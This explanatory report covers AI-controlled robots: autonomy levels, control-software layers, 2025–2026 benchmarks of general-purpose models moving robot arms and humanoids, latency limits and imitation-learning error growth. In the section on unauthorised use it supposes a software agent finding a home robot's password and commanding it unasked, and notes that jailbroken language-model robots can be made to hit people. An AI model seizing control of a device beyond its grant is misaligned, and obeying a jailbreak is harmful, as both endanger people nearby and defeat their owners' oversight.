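# Limits on AI in robot bodies: what engineering prevents and what people forbid

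## What separates a software agent from an autonomous robot?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. A software agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions on computers, such as running code or using websites. Software agents in 2026 write programs and carry out long computer tasks with little help. Robots are far behind them. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that delivery robots and warehouse pickers had reached commercial use, while most tasks that require a robot to handle or assemble objects were still limited to the laboratory. The gap comes partly from what engineers cannot yet make a robot do and partly from what people do not allow it to do, whether or not it could.

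The robotics vocabulary of ISO, the international standards body, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning" (ISO, 2021). "Actuated" means that motors or similar devices move it. The vocabulary defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and a machine can have more or less of it. A humanoid is a robot with roughly human form, usually two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. A draft of the vocabulary's next edition, which ISO has put before its members, defines a humanoid more narrowly, as a robot with body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human (ISO, 2025).

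"Embodied AI" is a looser term than any of these. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) use it for the overlap between software agents and classical robots, which excludes chatbots because they have no body and many factory arms because they can't reason. Perlo and colleagues also concede that the term is partly marketing, meant to set recent work apart from ordinary robotics.

### From remote control to autonomy

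Human involvement in a robot's work is a matter of degree. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, is at one end of the scale. In October 2025 the company 1X showed its home humanoid, NEO, to The Wall Street Journal. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the robot did nothing autonomously in that demonstration; an operator in a virtual-reality headset steered it. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article, describes an early press trial under the same kind of control, in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Since a person was in control, at least part of the difficulty came from the robot's body and its link to the operator, and a better AI model would not remove that part.

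In supervised operation, the middle of the scale, the machine chooses most of its own movements while a person watches, approves or takes over. ISO describes a semi-autonomous mode in which a person's commands and the robot's program act at the same time and either can override the other. For example, the person may correct the steering, or the program may block a command that would steer the robot into a wall. 1X's NEO, as sold, fits this category. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that NEO comes with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule a remote expert for chores it can't do alone.

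In unsupervised operation, the most autonomous case, nobody chooses or approves the robot's actions while it works. The Californian company Figure came close to this in September 2026, when it sent humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 homes not used in their training to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Figure reported that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that this result had not been peer reviewed. Figure also reported that the robots recovered from mistakes without direct human intervention, but this does not mean that nobody was at hand to stop them.

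Most industrial robots do not fit on this scale. An arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames needs no person to choose its movements, but it follows a script and would make the same movements if the frame were missing. Autonomy requires sensing and choice as well as the absence of a person, so Rivière and Denain leave such machines out of their count of autonomous robots.

### The layers between a request and a motor

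Robots already compete at tasks like carrying a full cup of coffee across a kitchen. The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 included serving drinks without spilling, according to The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’*. Engineers usually place several layers of software between the request for coffee and the movement of the robot's joints.

- The reasoning model interprets the request and the camera images and sets the next goal: pick up the cup, go round the table, put the cup down by the person who asked.
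- The learned policy, a neural network trained on robot data, turns that goal and the latest sensor readings into motion targets, such as where the wrist should be and how far the fingers should close.
- The whole-body controller turns the desired motion into joint commands and keeps the robot balanced. When the arm reaches forward with the cup, this layer shifts the hips back.
- The motor controllers apply the torque at each joint.

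Some designs merge layers. A vision-language-action model (VLA), trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands, can serve as both the reasoning model and the learned policy. Under direct control, a general-purpose model chooses the motion targets itself, without a learned policy. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way.

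The layers run at very different speeds, measured in hertz (Hz), or updates per second. The speeds below come from Figure's *Helix* (February 2025) and *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026), and from four research systems, most of them on the Unitree G1, a lightweight humanoid: *DemoHLM* (2025), *SENTINEL* (2025), *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) and *WB-WAM* (2026).

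| Layer | Figure's humanoids | Research humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 7–9 Hz | – |
| Learned policy | 200 Hz | 10–20 Hz |
| Whole-body controller | 1,000 Hz | 50 Hz |
| Commands to the motors | 1,000 Hz | 200–500 Hz |

The lowest layer follows a very simple rule. The controller in *SENTINEL* is of a standard type, proportional–derivative control, which in its usual form computes the torque at a joint as

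$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $q$ is the measured joint angle, $\dot q$ its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. The joint behaves like a damped spring. If the weight of the coffee pulls the forearm below its target angle, the difference grows and the torque grows with it. Nothing in the formula refers to coffee, and 200 times a second is fast enough only because the calculation is so small.

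A robot walking at one metre per second covers about 12 centimetres between outputs of a reasoning model running at 8 Hz. *LeVERB* (2025) gives this delay as the reason for splitting the work between a large model and a faster controller, since a humanoid needs rapid feedback to stay stable and a large model responds too late. Figure describes a similar trade-off, in which models with broad knowledge are slow and fast policies lack that breadth.

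A second remedy is to plan several movements at once. A VLA typically outputs an "action chunk", a short sequence of future actions, and the robot carries it out while the model computes the next. Kadam and Parsa (2026) list the reported speeds of the main models in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, for example, needs about 64 milliseconds on a data-centre processor to compute 16 actions. At 120 Hz, those actions last about 133 milliseconds, so the model can finish the next chunk before the robot runs out of actions. If the robot waits for each new chunk before moving again, it pauses between chunks. If it computes the next chunk while moving, the new plan may not match the old one, and the arm jerks at the changeover. Newer methods leave the actions the robot is about to carry out unchanged and fit the rest of the new chunk to them.

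The later actions in a chunk are based on outdated images. *WB-WAM* executes 20 actions at 20 Hz before it plans again from new images, so each plan lasts one second. During that second, the whole-body controller updates 50 times and the motors receive 500 commands. The robot can keep correcting its balance, but if someone pushes a chair into its path, the plan does not account for the chair until the next round.

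Figure's January 2026 demonstration used all of these layers in a kitchen. By the company's own account, the robot emptied and refilled a dishwasher in four minutes without human intervention, walking with dishes in its hands. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the company gave no error rate and no number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. A plastic plate survives jolts that would empty a full cup.

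### What a software task leaves out

A software agent that edits the wrong file can usually restore the old version, but a robot that spills coffee cannot put it back. Some software actions, such as making a payment or sending a message, may also be final, but a developer can often give the agent a copy of the real system to practise on. The nearest equivalent for a robot is a simulated kitchen, and a task that is easy in simulation may fail on the real machine. Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests in simulation. They halted their trials on real robots after the model repeatedly issued unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment, though no one was hurt.

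The robot also cannot simply wait for its next command. If a software agent's model takes a minute to produce a command, the files are still there. A humanoid on two legs is usually dynamically stable, meaning that it stays upright only while its controller is balancing it. It must keep balancing even when it stands still with the cup, and cutting the power may make it fall and spill the coffee.

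A robot must also control its grip, because it can drop a paper cup by holding it too loosely or crush it by holding it too tightly. The right force depends on weight, friction and stiffness, which a camera does not measure. Figure therefore builds touch sensors into its robots' fingertips and claims that they register forces as small as three grams. Figure also notes that lifting an object changes the robot's balance and that taking a step changes its reach, so engineers cannot treat walking and carrying as separate problems. A software agent has no comparable problem, since opening a file does not affect whether it stays logged in.

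The last and most serious difference is that a robot can injure people near it, such as a child who runs between it and the table. Perlo and colleagues note that embodied systems can cause immediate physical damage more easily than purely virtual ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* in 2025, advised people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which is more space than most kitchens allow. Companies often solve the problem by keeping robots and people apart. Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan works in a zone without humans, according to Rivière and Denain, and Market Business News reports that BMW added barriers and partitions for its factory trial of a Figure humanoid.

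### Connection, supervision and unauthorised use

Talk of "putting AI into robots" runs together three changes that need separate decisions, or in one case no decision by anyone.

People can connect a model to a robot by writing an interface that turns the model's outputs into movements. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra two commands, one to move the arms and grippers and one to give up. The connection determines what the model can move, but not whether a person approves each movement, watches with a hand on a stop button, or is absent.

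People may also stop supervising a robot that already works, without changing the model or the machine. In the kitchen, this happens when the owner stops watching the robot carry the coffee. 1X intends it to happen gradually with NEO. According to SMARTmania, a remote expert guides the robot through an unfamiliar chore, and the robot should then manage similar work with less help. People can also stop supervising a robot that has no general-purpose model, such as the welding arm.

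An AI system could gain control of a robot that nobody meant it to use. Suppose that a software agent, while working on something unrelated, finds the password to the kitchen robot on the home network and starts sending it commands, although nobody connected the two or decided to stop supervising. The remote access this requires is an ordinary product feature, since a NEO owner can steer the robot from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset. The closest evidence is about misuse by people. Perlo and colleagues cite research showing that robots built on language models inherit their weakness to "jailbreaking", instructions written to get around a model's safeguards, so a malicious person could make a robot drive into someone. This is good evidence that robots are open to misuse, but much weaker evidence that an AI system would take one over on its own.

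A measure aimed at one of these changes may not address another. A ban on connecting frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to robots would restrict only the developers who obey it, and a stolen password would still work. Better passwords would not affect whether the robot can safely handle hot coffee unsupervised.

### Engineering limits and imposed limits

An engineering limit is something a robot cannot yet do. In 44% of Figure's home trials, for example, the robots failed to complete the task, even though no rule prohibited them from doing it.

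An imposed limit is something people forbid a robot or its AI to do, whether or not it is able to. For example, NEO's owner can mark the bathroom as off limits, even though the robot could walk in. SMARTmania notes that the robot then doesn't clean that room.

In everyday language, "can't" can mean either unable or forbidden. Road to VR, citing 1X's chief executive, reports that NEO "can't" pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. Its arms are probably too weak for a heavy box, but the limit on hot pans is more likely a decision by the company, which also blocks cooking altogether on the first robots it delivers. One way to tell the two kinds of limit apart is to ask whether the robot would do the task well if the rule were removed.

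Some limits fail to sort cleanly under that test. Suppose that the makers of the coffee robot keep it slow because they cannot guarantee that it will stop in time. A machine moving at speed $v$, with a delay $t$ before it starts to brake and a deceleration $a$, needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to come to rest. With a delay of a quarter of a second and a deceleration of one metre per second squared, both chosen only for illustration, a robot moving at one metre per second needs 75 centimetres. At a quarter of that speed it needs about nine. The lower figure happens to be the one that ISO gives for robot arms, 250 millimetres per second, in its definition of "reduced speed", a safety function that caps how fast a machine may move. A walking robot held to the same cap would take 16 seconds to cross a four-metre kitchen.

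The robot's motors could go faster, but people have capped its speed because it can't yet stop safely at higher speeds. Stopping is even harder on two legs, where braking hard may cause a fall. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but an observer can't tell from slowness alone whether a robot is cautious or clumsy. Removing the cap before solving the stopping problem would make the robot faster and more dangerous, and even with the problem solved, the robot in the kitchen would go no faster until someone accepted the evidence and raised the cap.

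## Can a general-purpose AI model drive a robot?

By late 2026, frontier models could move a robot arm through simple tasks by choosing its motion targets themselves, though slowly and with many failures. They were much further from being able to make a robot walk, partly because they took too long to respond. Only a year earlier, the best models had struggled to get a robot to bring someone a packet of butter, even though the robot handled its own driving.

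### Tests that left the movement to the robot

The butter test comes from *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), and its October 2025 results are now out of date. The test used a small wheeled robot without arms, whose own software built maps, planned paths and avoided obstacles. The model received photos and the map and chose commands such as driving forward, turning or going to a point on the map. Three people did the same six tasks remotely with the same commands, and nobody told them the tasks or the layout in advance.

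The people completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. Each model had five attempts at each task, so Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came second with 11. These samples are too small to rank the models, but the gap between the models and the people is too large to be due to chance.

Much of that gap had little to do with driving. In one task, the user had left the spot marked on the map, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. Every person did this, but no model did in any attempt. In another, the robot had to wait until the user confirmed taking the butter. xAI's Grok 4 once announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. A version of Gemini that Google had trained further for robots scored 27%, below the general-purpose version.

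Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested a different use of a model, helping people program a robot. In August 2025, two teams of four Anthropic employees, none of them robot experts, tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. On the tasks both teams finished, the Claude team took about half as long, and its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the dog and its sensors. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously. At one point the Claude team told the dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and the organiser had to grab the dog.

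Claude Opus 4.1, the model of that time, couldn't do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a second round, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked with no human help except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. The model took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The Claude team had needed 181 minutes and the other team 361.

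Opus 4.7 then failed to fetch the ball. Its program got the dog behind the ball but couldn't control the ball while pushing it home. People with a handheld controller had managed this after some practice by watching the ball drift and correcting their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the dog itself was capable of it.

The speed-up therefore applies to software work on a robot, such as finding the right connection, reading a sensor, or writing a program that detects a ball. Ilie and colleagues stress that none of their tasks involved low-level control. The human times also come from just two teams of beginners, and the model had only three trials.

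### How direct control works

With direct control, the model itself does the job that the robot's own software did in those tests. As recently as July 2026, this barely worked. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Claude Plays Robotics*, in which frontier models completed at most 5.5% of the tasks in a simulated set of 40, although newer models made more progress on them.

In Zhang and colleagues' own set-up, picking up a pair of scissors works like this:

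1. The model receives the instruction, three camera images (one from above, one from each wrist) and 14 numbers that give the position, orientation and grip of the robot's two hands.
2. It replies with new values for any of the 14 numbers, for example a point just above the hinge of the scissors. It has to estimate this point from the images, since it gets no depth measurements.
3. Ordinary software, with no learning in it, checks the target and converts it into joint commands. If the arm can't reach the target, the robot stays still and the model gets an error message.
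4. The arm moves. The model receives new images, along with the distance by which the hand missed its target, and chooses again.

The loop can run up to 100 times. The conversion in the third step is pure geometry. An arm's dimensions determine the hand's pose $x$ for any set of joint angles $q$, so that $x = f(q)$. The software works backwards from the model's target $x^*$ and looks for joint angles $q^*$ that satisfy

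$$f(q^*) = x^*$$

Engineers call this inverse kinematics. It includes nothing specific to scissors, and it doesn't guarantee that the arm will miss the other objects on the table. Zhang and colleagues also left out ready-made commands such as "pick" and "place", because these would have solved part of the task for the model.

The new images matter as much as the targets. In one trial the researchers reversed the signs of the coordinates without explaining the change to the model. GPT-6 Astra sent the hand the wrong way, and the next wrist image showed the edge of the table. The model then wrote that it had confused forward and back, and after 19 calls it had lifted the scissors. It succeeded in four of eight scenes that it could solve under normal conditions. The permitted range of coordinates in its instructions had also changed sign, which may have given it a clue.

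### GPT-6 Astra against specialised policies

RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot with two arms. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task, for 2,100 trials in total, and compared its success rate with the published scores of 40 specialised policies trained on robot data. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of trials, ahead of DM0.5, the best specialised policy, at 19.34%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of trials with the same interface, and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92% of a smaller run of 420 trials.

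The averages hide large differences between groups of tasks. Success rates are in per cent:

| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best specialised policy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied scenes | 30.50 | 10.95 | 17.00 |
| Precision | 4.00 | 16.75 | 20.42 |
| Long sequences | 8.25 | 19.50 | 32.25 |
| Memory | 38.67 | 47.44 | 47.44 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00 | 2.08 | 4.42 |

Astra leads in two of the five groups. Without the open-ended instructions, which the specialised policies almost always fail, DM0.5 would beat Astra on RoboDojo by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra did best when the hard part was working out what to do. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, against 4.7% for the best specialised policy. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best specialised policy did in 59.3% of attempts. In a mahjong task, it could pick out the correct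 tile but completed none of its 50 attempts, while one specialised policy completed 90%.

The comparison also isn't quite fair. The language models received a written description of each task and of the stages that earn partial credit, and the specialised policies did not. Nobody re-ran those policies with the extra text, so a lead of three percentage points is weak evidence that Astra is better. But the text can't explain all of Astra's result, because GPT-5.5 also had it and almost always failed. The interface may have held Astra back. Astra received only the two latest sets of images and no depth measurements, so its 4% on precision tasks partly reflects those limits.

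*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar level of ability. With the researchers' own interface, Astra scored 26.92% on RoboDojo. The researchers also built simulated tasks that are easy to understand but require exact alignment and combined turning and sliding movements, and Astra succeeded in 11.1% of them. On real robots it succeeded in 40% of trials, handling simple pick-and-place reliably but failing some of the harder tasks every time.

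Zhang and colleagues got much worse results on real arms than in simulation before stopping the trials for safety. They kept records of 33 attempts at 12 tasks, and only one, stacking bowls, fully succeeded. Because the test was interrupted, these records don't give a success rate, but they are a reason not to assume that simulated scores will carry over to real robots.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a much higher RoboDojo score, 81.9%. Astra first studied the benchmark's training demonstrations and wrote itself notes and helper programs. It was then allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. Most of the improvement came from the extra steps, which roughly tripled the success rate. Astra often detected failed actions and retried them, but the normal limit cut these attempts short. Studying many demonstrations may also work better than seeing one.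 When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra a single example from a different layout of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and to 12.9% with a written account.

Neither aid transfers easily to a real kitchen. Recording demonstrations with a real robot takes time and money. Extra steps are useful only while the task can still be saved, and a real arm has mechanical limits and people waiting for it. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that longer attempts did little to improve success in tests on eight real robot set-ups.

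### Direct and hybrid control compared

Specialised policies are good at the precise movements that Astra gets wrong, so it makes sense to combine the two. Hybrid control pairs a general-purpose model with a learned robot policy or a learned whole-body controller. In September 2026, the robotics company Galbot tested this by pairing Astra with π0.5, a VLA (Galbot Team, 2026, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*). On RoboDojo, the VLA proposes the next 50 movements. Astra reviews the proposal and either lets the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 movements or substitutes up to five of its own.

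| Simulated test | Direct control | Hybrid control | π0.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 10 tasks | 13 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 15.67% |
| RoboLab, 10 tasks | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| RoboCasa, 15 household tasks | 25 of 75 | 29 of 75 | 17 of 75 |
| Dexterous hands, 10 tasks (mean score out of 100) | 16.6 | 61.6 | 44.2 |

On RoboDojo, hybrid control nearly doubled the number of successes, although 85.6% of the movements came unchanged from the VLA. Astra helped mostly by redirecting a hand or correcting the target before the VLA continued. Galbot had chosen mostly tasks on which the VLA did badly alone, which left plenty of room for such corrections. Galbot also took the VLA's solo RoboDojo score from published results rather than running the VLA again.

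The VLA's help was useless on RoboLab, where most tasks involve picking up an object with one arm and putting it somewhere else. Astra could already do nearly all of these tasks, and the VLA had not been trained on them, so Astra had to correct its poor suggestions. The household tests showed a similar pattern. Hybrid control did better on tasks from the VLA's training, while direct control did better on new combinations of steps, with 14 successes in 25 against 9 for hybrid control. Overall, the difference between 25 and 29 successes in 75 is small enough to be chance.

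A general-purpose model can also make a robot worse at a task its policy already does well. When the task was to set up a coffee mug, the VLA alone succeeded in three of five attempts, while neither version with Astra succeeded once. Astra doesn't reliably judge when to leave the policy alone.

Direct control had its weakest results on tasks that involve turning an object within the hand. Galbot asked Astra to keep a cylinder turning between a robot's fingers, which requires some fingers to let go and reposition while others hold on. Astra couldn't change its grip this way without risking a drop. A controller trained for that one task kept the cylinder at the right angle 76.9% of the time, compared with 0.51% for Astra. In a similar test, Astra held on to a block in all five attempts but turned it too slowly.

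### Nine models on the same arms

Tests of one model can't show a trend, so in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same pair of physical arms. The title refers to Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat specialised ones. The six tasks came from RoboDojo and included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting three objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts per task in each of its settings, with at most 40 actions per attempt. Software limited how far an arm could move at once.

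Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 48.4%, 0.13 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. These scores are averages that include partial credit, and complete success was fairly rare. In the safe task, for example, a model earns 25% for each object it puts in the safe and the last 25% for closing the lid. The stronger models usually failed because of a mistake they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach.

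Some of the progress came from checking a grasp instead of relying on a sensor reading. A gripper holding the thin wall of a bowl gives almost the same reading as an empty gripper. The five stronger models checked by lifting the bowl, and they stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts. The four weaker models often let go of bowls they were already holding and succeeded in at most 25% of attempts.

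Leet and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of the models that set a new record when they came out. Performance, they report, doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026. The quantity that doubled is the average task score, so the fitted curve is

$$S(t) = S_0 \cdot 2^{t/53.9}$$

with $t$ in days. Starting from 48.4%, it reaches 100% after about 56 days and then predicts scores that can't exist. The curve has to flatten within two months or so of the best model's release, whatever happens to robotics. Leet and colleagues adapted their method from METR, an organisation that tracks how long a software task AI models can complete. Task length has no upper limit, so it can keep doubling in a way that a percentage can't.

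The evidence is also thin. Four months is only long enough for little more than two doublings. Whether Gemini 4 Argon set a record depends on those 0.13 points, and without its record the estimate drops to around 42 days. Leet and colleagues give a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days, but this covers only chance variation between attempts at the same six tasks. Six other tasks, or another robot, could have given a different rate. The models hardly improved on one of the six tasks, standing two bottles upright. In 180 attempts, they managed one bottle six times and never both, partly because the bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach.

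The improvement is hard to doubt, because speed and cost changed as well. The best rate rose from 12.4 to 54.4 completed steps per hour in 57 days. The lowest cost fell from $2.36 to $0.38 per step, but not with the fastest model. The fastest setting, a version of Astra, cost $4.51 per step, so filling the safe and closing it would cost about $18 at that average price. These results support the claim that new general-purpose models were improving very quickly at moving arms in 2026. A forecast for 2028 would need tasks hard enough that models don't reach the maximum score.

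### Where individual actions fail

A success rate doesn't show which part of a task went wrong. In late 2026, *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues) examined Astra's attempts on 12 sets of manipulation tasks one action at a time. Astra had to state the purpose of each action, such as closing the gripper around a handle. A second copy of Astra, the critic, then used images from before and after the action to check whether it had achieved that purpose, and sorted the failures by type.

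Grasping was the most common problem in nine of the ten sets that did not centre on touch. Three in five grasp failures happened as the gripper closed. Astra had moved the hand to the right object but missed by a small distance, so the gripper typically pinched only an edge or closed just beside it. In nearly one in ten grasp failures, Astra tried to lift or carry something it had already dropped. For plugs and other parts that must fit closely, the main problem was alignment instead.

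Astra eventually recovered from 57.7% of its failures, and about half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. It recovered from only about a third of alignment failures, though, and more attempts didn't help because it couldn't judge the last few millimetres.

Du and colleagues also report that only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order, and they take this as a sign of reliable understanding. The figure may understate such errors, because the critic counted one when an action contradicted Astra's stated purpose, so an action that faithfully carried out a mistaken plan could go uncounted. The RoboDojo results better support the same conclusion, since Astra did well there on tasks that depend on understanding an instruction.

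Using Astra to judge Astra is another weakness. On 400 actions that people had labelled independently, the critic agreed with them 79% of the time on whether the action succeeded. Agreement rose above 90% after the labellers reviewed the disputed cases, but by then they had seen the critic's answers, and they accepted many of them. Leet and colleagues also used Astra to grade videos of their trials, including those of its competitors, so their scores may contain similar errors.

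### What slow answers rule out

Most of these tasks let the robot wait, so inference latency, the time a model takes to produce an answer, only made them slower. A humanoid that must keep its balance could fall while waiting.

The Galbot Team measured this in a simulated obstacle course for a humanoid. Each call to Astra returned a plan for half a second of movement, made up of 1,625 numbers for the body's height, speed, tilt and joints. The longest attempt covered 30 seconds of movement and took 250 calls, averaging 39.86 seconds each:

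$$250 \times 39.86\ \text{s} = 9{,}965\ \text{s} \approx 2\ \text{h}\ 46\ \text{min}$$

The simulator paused its physics during every call, so the humanoid was frozen for most of those three hours. On average, the robot moved for 0.12 seconds between calls. To control a real robot at that rate, the model would have to answer about 330 times faster. An 80-fold speed-up would be enough if the robot carried out each half-second plan to the end, but the robot would then react less often. A specialised planner called PASSAGE needed about 0.08 seconds per plan.

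A real humanoid would be on the floor long before the first answer arrived. As a rough model, treat it as a rigid pole with its mass one metre above the ground. A small lean $\theta_0$ then grows as

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$$

where $g$ is gravity and $l$ the height of the mass. A lean of one degree becomes 20 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. No model that needs 40 seconds, or even five, can choose the movements that prevent the fall.

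Speed wasn't Astra's only problem. A learned controller turned its plans into joint commands and did much of the balancing, so this was not pure direct control. Even with that help, and with time paused while it planned, Astra failed to reach the goal in all five attempts. In the last, the robot stayed upright but ended 6.5 metres short, while PASSAGE finished the course in 13 seconds.

The 40-second figure is specific to this experiment. Astra's fastest setting on Leet and colleagues' arms completed a step of a task every 1.1 minutes, so single answers there probably took seconds. That is acceptable for an arm at a table, although Gemini 4 Argon sometimes left the arms stretched out for so long while it computed that a motor overheated and ended the trial. Slow answers are also a problem whenever something else moves. In RoboDojo, Astra caught the right object on a moving conveyor in only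 4% of attempts, and a person reaching across a kitchen counter moves less predictably than a conveyor.

A model can avoid the delay by writing the robot's control program in advance. In a separate simulated test by Zhang and colleagues, Astra wrote a program to play the piano with two robot hands, and the program then sent commands 20 times a second without any further calls to the model. After 33 tries, it played "Twinkle, Twinkle" with a score of 0.90 out of 1, about as well as a controller trained by trial and error. But a program written in advance can only handle changes that its author allowed for, and the same program's score dropped to 0.68 when the researchers moved the tune up by two semitones.

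Hybrid control deals with the balance problem more directly. Galbot let Astra choose a walking speed and direction, or a target for the hands, while a learned whole-body controller updated the robot's movements 50 times a second. Astra scored higher than the best of three published learning methods on 13 of 30 simulated humanoid tasks, but it had exact information about the scene that a real robot's cameras would not provide. In another simulated test, which included bending, carrying and handing over objects, Astra succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports the same arrangement on a real humanoid, with a fast controller moving the legs and Astra choosing what to do.

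A coffee robot built this way could stand safely with the cup while the model computed the robot's next move. Changing the plan would still take seconds or longer, so something faster than the model would have to handle emergency stops. Someone also has to build the fast parts. Astra learned nothing about balance from being connected to a whole-body controller, which had to be trained first.

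## Why is physical skill harder to train than language?

Language models learned from text that people had already written. Nobody had kept a comparable record of what hands and motors do during physical work, so robot developers have to produce much of their training data themselves. Errors also do more damage in physical tasks, because every movement changes the situation the robot faces next.

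In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at board games and reasoning tests, but couldn't match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine them, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent. The paradox has exceptions, since robots have learned to do backflips, which most adults can't. It also doesn't explain why a particular training method fails.

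### How a VLA learns from demonstrations

Developers usually build a VLA in three steps:

1. They start with a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text and images. It turns pieces of an image and words into lists of numbers and processes them together. At this stage it can name a cup in a photo, but it has no output that moves an arm.
2. They add an action output. In some designs the model picks each movement from a fixed list of values, much as a language model picks the next word. In others, an extra network starts from random numbers and refines them over several rounds into a smooth series of movements.
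3. They train the model on demonstrations, which pair camera images and an instruction with the movements that a person or a program made at each moment. The model usually learns to output a chunk of movements at once.

The robot learns what a mug looks like in the first step, so demonstrations don't have to teach it that. But text and photos contain very little information about how firmly to grip one.

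The third step is imitation learning, and its simplest form is called behaviour cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write its objective as

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert who gives the demonstrations, and $\pi$ is a candidate policy from $\Pi$, the set of policies the network could represent. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the cup and the robot's joints, and $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states that the expert encounters. The loss $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures how far the policy's action in a state is from the expert's, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those states. The goal of training is to find $\hat{\pi}$, the policy with the smallest average loss.

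Language models start out in nearly the same way, by learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote, so the training objective alone can't explain why robots lag behind.

### Why small errors grow

The weak point of the formula is $d_{\pi^*}$, because training measures errors only in the expert's states, while a robot at work ends up in states that its own actions produce. Suppose the coffee robot's hand drifts two centimetres to the left of the cup's handle. The people who demonstrated the task never reached from there, so the robot's next movement is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong movement takes the hand even further from anything in the demonstrations. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

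Ross and Bagnell had earlier proved a limit on the damage, which Ross and colleagues restate as

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a task, with each step costing at most 1. $T$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert in one of the expert's states. The square has a simple origin. The first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ each time, and after it the policy may get all the remaining steps wrong, of which there are at most $T$.

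If mistakes didn't affect later steps, a policy that errs once in 1,000 steps would make 0.1 mistakes on average in a 100-step task. The bound allows 10. It allows 40 for 200 steps and 1,000 for 1,000 steps, so every step could be wrong. A policy that issues 20 movements per second reaches 1,000 steps in 50 seconds.

This is the worst case, but Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the growth actually happens. A program trained to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item must, in use, rely on its own previous answer. Its expected number of mistakes is

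$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

With the same error rate of one in 1,000, this comes to 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000 steps, so a task ten times as long produces about 60 times as many mistakes.

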